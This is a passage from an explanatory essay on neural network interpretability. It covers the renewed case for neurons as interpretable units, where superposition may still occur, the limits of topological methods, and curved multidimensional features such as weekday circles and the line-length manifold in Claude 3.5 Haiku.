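In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Nick Cammarata made the broadest challenge in October. He had co-written *Zoom In* and helped Olah frame its argument, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

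In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and Olah misread the car circuit in 2019. They thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later neurons to retrieve, but he now says that nothing reads that combination. This is a serious objection because there is no reason to think the network is storing a feature unless a later step recovers it, as *W*ᵀ does in the toy model after *W* packs the features together. Cammarata adds that he never saw another such circuit and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

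Olah now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). *Zoom In* had ruled out this kind of shared property, and the V shape would also have to explain why the neuron responds to furry legs.

Cammarata's experiments with image networks are stronger evidence. He retrained InceptionV1 with more recent architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car. If networks used superposition when they ran short of neurons, these neurons should have mixed unrelated things instead.

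Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its neurons can output negative or positive numbers, and he counts the two sides, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most of the apparent polysemanticity arises as neurons extend their original job to neighbouring cases. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

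This seems hard to reconcile with the median score of 0 in 2023, but that study examined a tiny model with a single layer, while the other examined a model with 32 billion parameters. The share of neurons that stand for one concept also depends, as Cammarata acknowledges, on how many weak activations you include and what you count as one concept. In his example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

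Weak activations may not matter much to the model, however. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

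In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by its inputs. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons may still respond to unrelated inputs, but this suggests that a neuron's effect on the output can be much simpler than the list of things that activate it.

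### How much this settles

The news report on Cammarata's essay also quotes critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's objection would hold even if most neurons had clear meanings, because knowing what each neuron means isn't enough to explain how they work together.

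The number of neurons is itself a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in their prediction error to at most 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire experiment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. It also rose with size in the other three families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, though in one of them by a factor of only 1.4.

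The study also found that the Goodfire figure depends on which neurons are counted. The original experiment left alone a group of neurons that are always on. Including that group raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all of them are ranked together. These results show that an explanation in terms of neurons can be very long, but not whether each neuron has one job. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% estimate.

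Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may exist elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to, but not in the neurons. Linsefors's reasons include that interference would create too much noise if superposition were everywhere, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

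The largest Gemma model illustrates the second reason. It uses about 286,000 neurons for a token, and all of them add their outputs to a vector with only a few thousand entries. If even a tenth of those neurons stand for different concepts, their output directions can't all be perpendicular. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues had also expected the pressure for superposition to be stronger in the residual stream, because it has no privileged basis. A model could therefore have neurons that each stand for one concept and still write their outputs in overlapping directions, much as the toy network represented five features in two dimensions.

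## What became of manifolds and topology?

By 2025 Olah had found topology much less useful than directions and circuits, as he wrote in his comment under the username colah3. He had tried hard to make topology useful, and counted his two visualization posts as part of that effort.

He did not say why topology had helped so little, but one likely reason is that it ignores distances and angles and deals only with properties that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of holes in a shape. For example, if the word vectors are man (1, 0), woman (1, 1), king (3, 0.1) and queen (3, 1), then king − man + woman lands next to "queen". Multiplying each word's second number by its first moves "king" to (3, 0.3) and "queen" to (3, 3), and leaves "man" and "woman" where they are. For words with a positive first number, this is a smooth stretch that division can undo, so no topological property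 changes. But king − man + woman is now (3, 1.3), which is 1.0 from "king" and 1.7 from "queen", so the analogy no longer works.

The other likely reason is that the 2014 theorem doesn't apply to many modern layers, because it assumed that a layer can't fold space. ReLU can collapse a tangled region to a point. With a skip connection, a layer can also compute *x* + 2 × ReLU(−*x*), which folds the line in half, so that −3 and 3 both become 3. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* shows that narrow ReLU networks without additions such as skip connections still can't unlink two rings.

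### Counting pieces and holes

Other researchers got measurable results from topology. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tracked the shape of data as it passed through trained networks. They said Olah's 2014 post inspired their work, but thought it had not reached the idea that networks change the topology of their data.

They used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces. Their sum is a rough measure of the shape's complexity. A solid disc scores 1, for its one piece, and a flat ring scores 2, for one piece and one loop. In the simplest of their three artificial datasets, one class was nine small discs and the other was a larger disc with nine holes, into which the small discs fitted. The first class scored 9 and the second 10. Another dataset had nine pairs of linked rings, and the third had nine sets of nested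 shells.

For each dataset and network design, Naitzat and colleagues trained at least 30 networks until they classified every training point correctly and made almost no errors on new points. They then computed the Betti numbers after each layer. Each class nearly always ended up as a single piece without holes. ReLU networks simplified the classes in fewer layers than tanh networks, and the linked rings took the most layers.

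In exact arithmetic, a tanh layer of constant width with invertible weights can't change the topology. Naitzat and colleagues attributed the changes they saw to rounding. A computer stores both tanh(20) and tanh(30) as exactly 1, which merges points that should stay apart.

They also tested real data, including the MNIST digits, which they first reduced from 784 dimensions to 50. Networks with ten layers learned to tell zeros from other digits, and the complexity of the zeros fell as follows:

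| Layer | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 525 | 525 |
| 2 | 356 | 106 |
| 4 | 233 | 13 |
| 6 | 156 | 1 |
| 8 | 30 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

These figures depend heavily on how close two images must be for the method to treat them as connected. The table uses the strictest of three settings. At the middle setting the zeros start at a complexity of 6, and at the loosest they start at 1, which leaves nothing to simplify.

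The experiments on artificial data are more convincing because the researchers knew the true shapes. They support Olah's idea that layers gradually untangle classes. But Betti numbers can't show whether a layer contains a wheel detector or how the next layer uses it, which were the questions Olah had turned to. The method was also hard to extend. In 2020, Naitzat and colleagues considered it well beyond anyone's ability to work out the topology of all cat images.

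### Weekdays on a circle

Manifolds reappeared in Olah's later research, but their use there owed little to topology. On the blog, a manifold was usually a whole class of data, such as every picture of a cat. In the later research, it is often the set of values that a single feature can take. The blog's closest example was a plot of handwritten ones ordered from leaning forward to leaning back, though this link is an inference from the texts.

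Days of the week show why such a feature might need more than one direction. They form a cycle, so a natural arrangement is a circle, with each day a seventh of a turn from the next:

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

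The first axis runs through Monday. Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on it, so a network also needs the second axis to distinguish them. The circle makes calendar arithmetic easy because adding two days is the same rotation from any starting day. That rotation takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday. On a straight line numbered 1 to 7, adding two days to Saturday would give 8, which doesn't correspond to any day.

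Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles like this in real language models. They took the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, grouped those that pointed in similar ways, and looked at the shape each group reconstructed. They found days, months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles in GPT-2, and days and months in Mistral 7B.

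To distinguish multidimensional features from pairs of ordinary ones, Engels and colleagues counted a feature as multidimensional only if it doesn't split into two independent features or into features that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test if they varied independently. The weekday circle lies in a plane, so it has two coordinates, but it passes because a value of 0.62 on the first axis leaves only two possible values on the second.

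They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to check whether the models use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved one day's activation vector to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the models towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. This is good evidence that the models calculate with the circle, but it doesn't show that such features are common. Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret, and did not know whether such features were rare or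 their method had missed them.

### Can a curve be linear?

An early version of this work led Olah to reconsider what "linear" meant in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he had co-written. In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he wrote that the paper's definition had combined the claim that each feature is a single direction with the claim that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. He considered the second claim much deeper, and by then he used "linear representation" to mean only that.

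This definition allows curved features but restricts their shape. If (0.62, 0.78) stands for Tuesday, then (0.31, 0.39) has to stand for a weaker Tuesday. Each point on the curve therefore lies on a ray from the origin, and only a change of angle can change the meaning. A network couldn't put Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (2, 0) and Wednesday at (3, 0), because these would be one feature at three strengths. (Olah allowed the rays to share a starting point other than zero.) The circles that Engels and colleagues found fit this definition. They usually had an extra dimension for intensity, which made the shape more like a cone.

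Much of the earlier evidence for directions still holds. Someone who wants to detect only Tuesday can use a single direction, the ray through Tuesday, but that ray has no special status among the infinitely many rays through the curve.

Olah suggested looking for continuity to decide whether the days of the week are better described as one curved feature or seven separate ones. For example, does a model place midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday? Engels and colleagues tried something similar with Mistral 7B. They found that "very early" on a given day lay towards the previous day on the model's circle of days, and "very late" lay towards the next.

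Olah was not at all confident that his definitions would last. But they explain why he could reject topology as a tool in the 2025 discussion and still reply there that linear representations "aren't necessarily in tension with the manifold hypothesis".

### How a model keeps track of a line's length

The most detailed study of such a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper with Olah among its seven authors. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. Unlike a person, who can see when a line is running out of room, a language model receives only a list of tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains or how wide the page is.

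In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters, including its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. The model computes this in four steps.

First, the model counts the characters since the last line break. Several attention heads, the parts of the model that bring in information from earlier tokens, make rough estimates. Each in effect multiplies a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short ones. Their outputs add up to a point on a curve that covers counts from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation along the curve.

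Second, the model measures the width of earlier lines in much the same way, which gives a point on another curve.

Third, attention heads compare the character count with the line width by rotating one curve against the other. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each character takes up 2° of a circle. A count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that rotates every count by 16° aligns them, and the cosine of the angle between them reaches its maximum of 1. The same head would respond to a count of 72 on a line of width 80, so it detects when eight characters remain, whatever the line width.

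If the model stored both numbers along a single line, it could only multiply them. The result, 42 × 50 = 2,100, would keep rising with the count and give no signal at the boundary. On a plain circle, the cosine at a count of 32, ten characters earlier, is still 0.94, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The real curve twists through more dimensions, so nearby counts become dissimilar faster. The model also uses several heads with different rotations, because a single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

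Finally, the model combines the space remaining with the length of the predicted next word. These two quantities lie in almost perpendicular parts of the activation space, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. Given one place with a line break and one without, it ranks them correctly about 91% of the time. In 2014 Olah doubted that networks should have to make their data separable by a flat boundary, but the earlier steps in this model do make it separable that way.

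To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation vectors with its average for other character counts. This changed the model's predictions of where to break the line. They also disrupted these predictions by inserting "@@", which can mark a place to start counting in listings of code changes. Some of the counting heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model became much less likely to start a new line. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

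### One curve, many features

Gurnee and colleagues started with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, rather than with the curve, and used it to find ten separate features for the character count. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. They compared these features to the curve detectors in image networks.

The weekday circle shows why an autoencoder divides a curve like this. The autoencoder's feature strengths can't be negative, so covering the circle with the two axes takes four directions, one for each end of each axis. Representing Tuesday with these takes a total strength of 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40, while a direction that points at Tuesday needs a strength of only 1. Training penalises total strength, so seven directions, one for each day, incur a smaller penalty than four.

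Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied how curved features affect what larger autoencoders learn. The worry is that a larger dictionary will divide the same continuous curve ever more finely, with no obvious place to stop, instead of finding new features. Gurnee and colleagues didn't see this with line length. Their dictionaries of different sizes had features with very similar ranges, although some features also split according to the width of the line.

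The ten features describe the character count accurately, with two or three active at a time. But explaining the computation with features means listing every interaction between them and the features for line width, whereas explaining it with the curve takes only a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax".

Superposition explains why feature directions may overlap slightly, but not why Monday's should be between Sunday's and Tuesday's. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* uses the circle formed by the days of the week to argue that explanations based on superposition are incomplete.

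### Should geometry come first?

In May 2026, Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* made the stronger claim that geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks, and that nobody can therefore fully understand a network's computations without them.

Its main example is a small model trained to predict the next image of a car moving in a valley. The model's activation vectors for the car's position lie along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation vector along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped somewhere else. Straight lines cause a similar problem on the weekday circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where the signal for any day is weak.

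Goodfire also showed a curve on which a language model arranges words by how they rhyme. An autoencoder had divided it among 23 features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" and names containing "tor" or "kor", but none that mentioned rhyme. Two weeks later, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gave a more favourable account of autoencoders. In real models, autoencoder features keep much of a curve's geometry, though they tend to divide it into overlapping regions. The researchers could recover whole curves by grouping features according to when they were active.

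Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* describes a newer method that looks for the larger shapes from the start, using a dictionary made of blocks of directions. Training limits how many blocks are active at once, but the directions within a block can combine freely. In InceptionV1, one block captured the full rotation of a curve, which both neurons and autoencoder features had split up. The block also explained an old puzzle about curve-detecting neurons. Some of them respond again after half a turn because they follow a part of the block that is the same for a curve and its upside-down version.

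Fel and colleagues found that most of 32,000 concepts in the image model DINOv3 had two to four dimensions, although each concept's block had room for 16. This is the best evidence so far that multidimensional features are the norm in a vision model. But the result partly reflects the method, since a dictionary of blocks can merge features that an autoencoder would keep apart. A block with several dimensions might also split into simpler features, in which case it would fail Engels and colleagues' test for multidimensional features.

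The line-length study gives some reason to keep both approaches. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without autoencoder features and made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. The curve then greatly simplified their account of the counting. For the steps that depend on meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum", they used only separate features.
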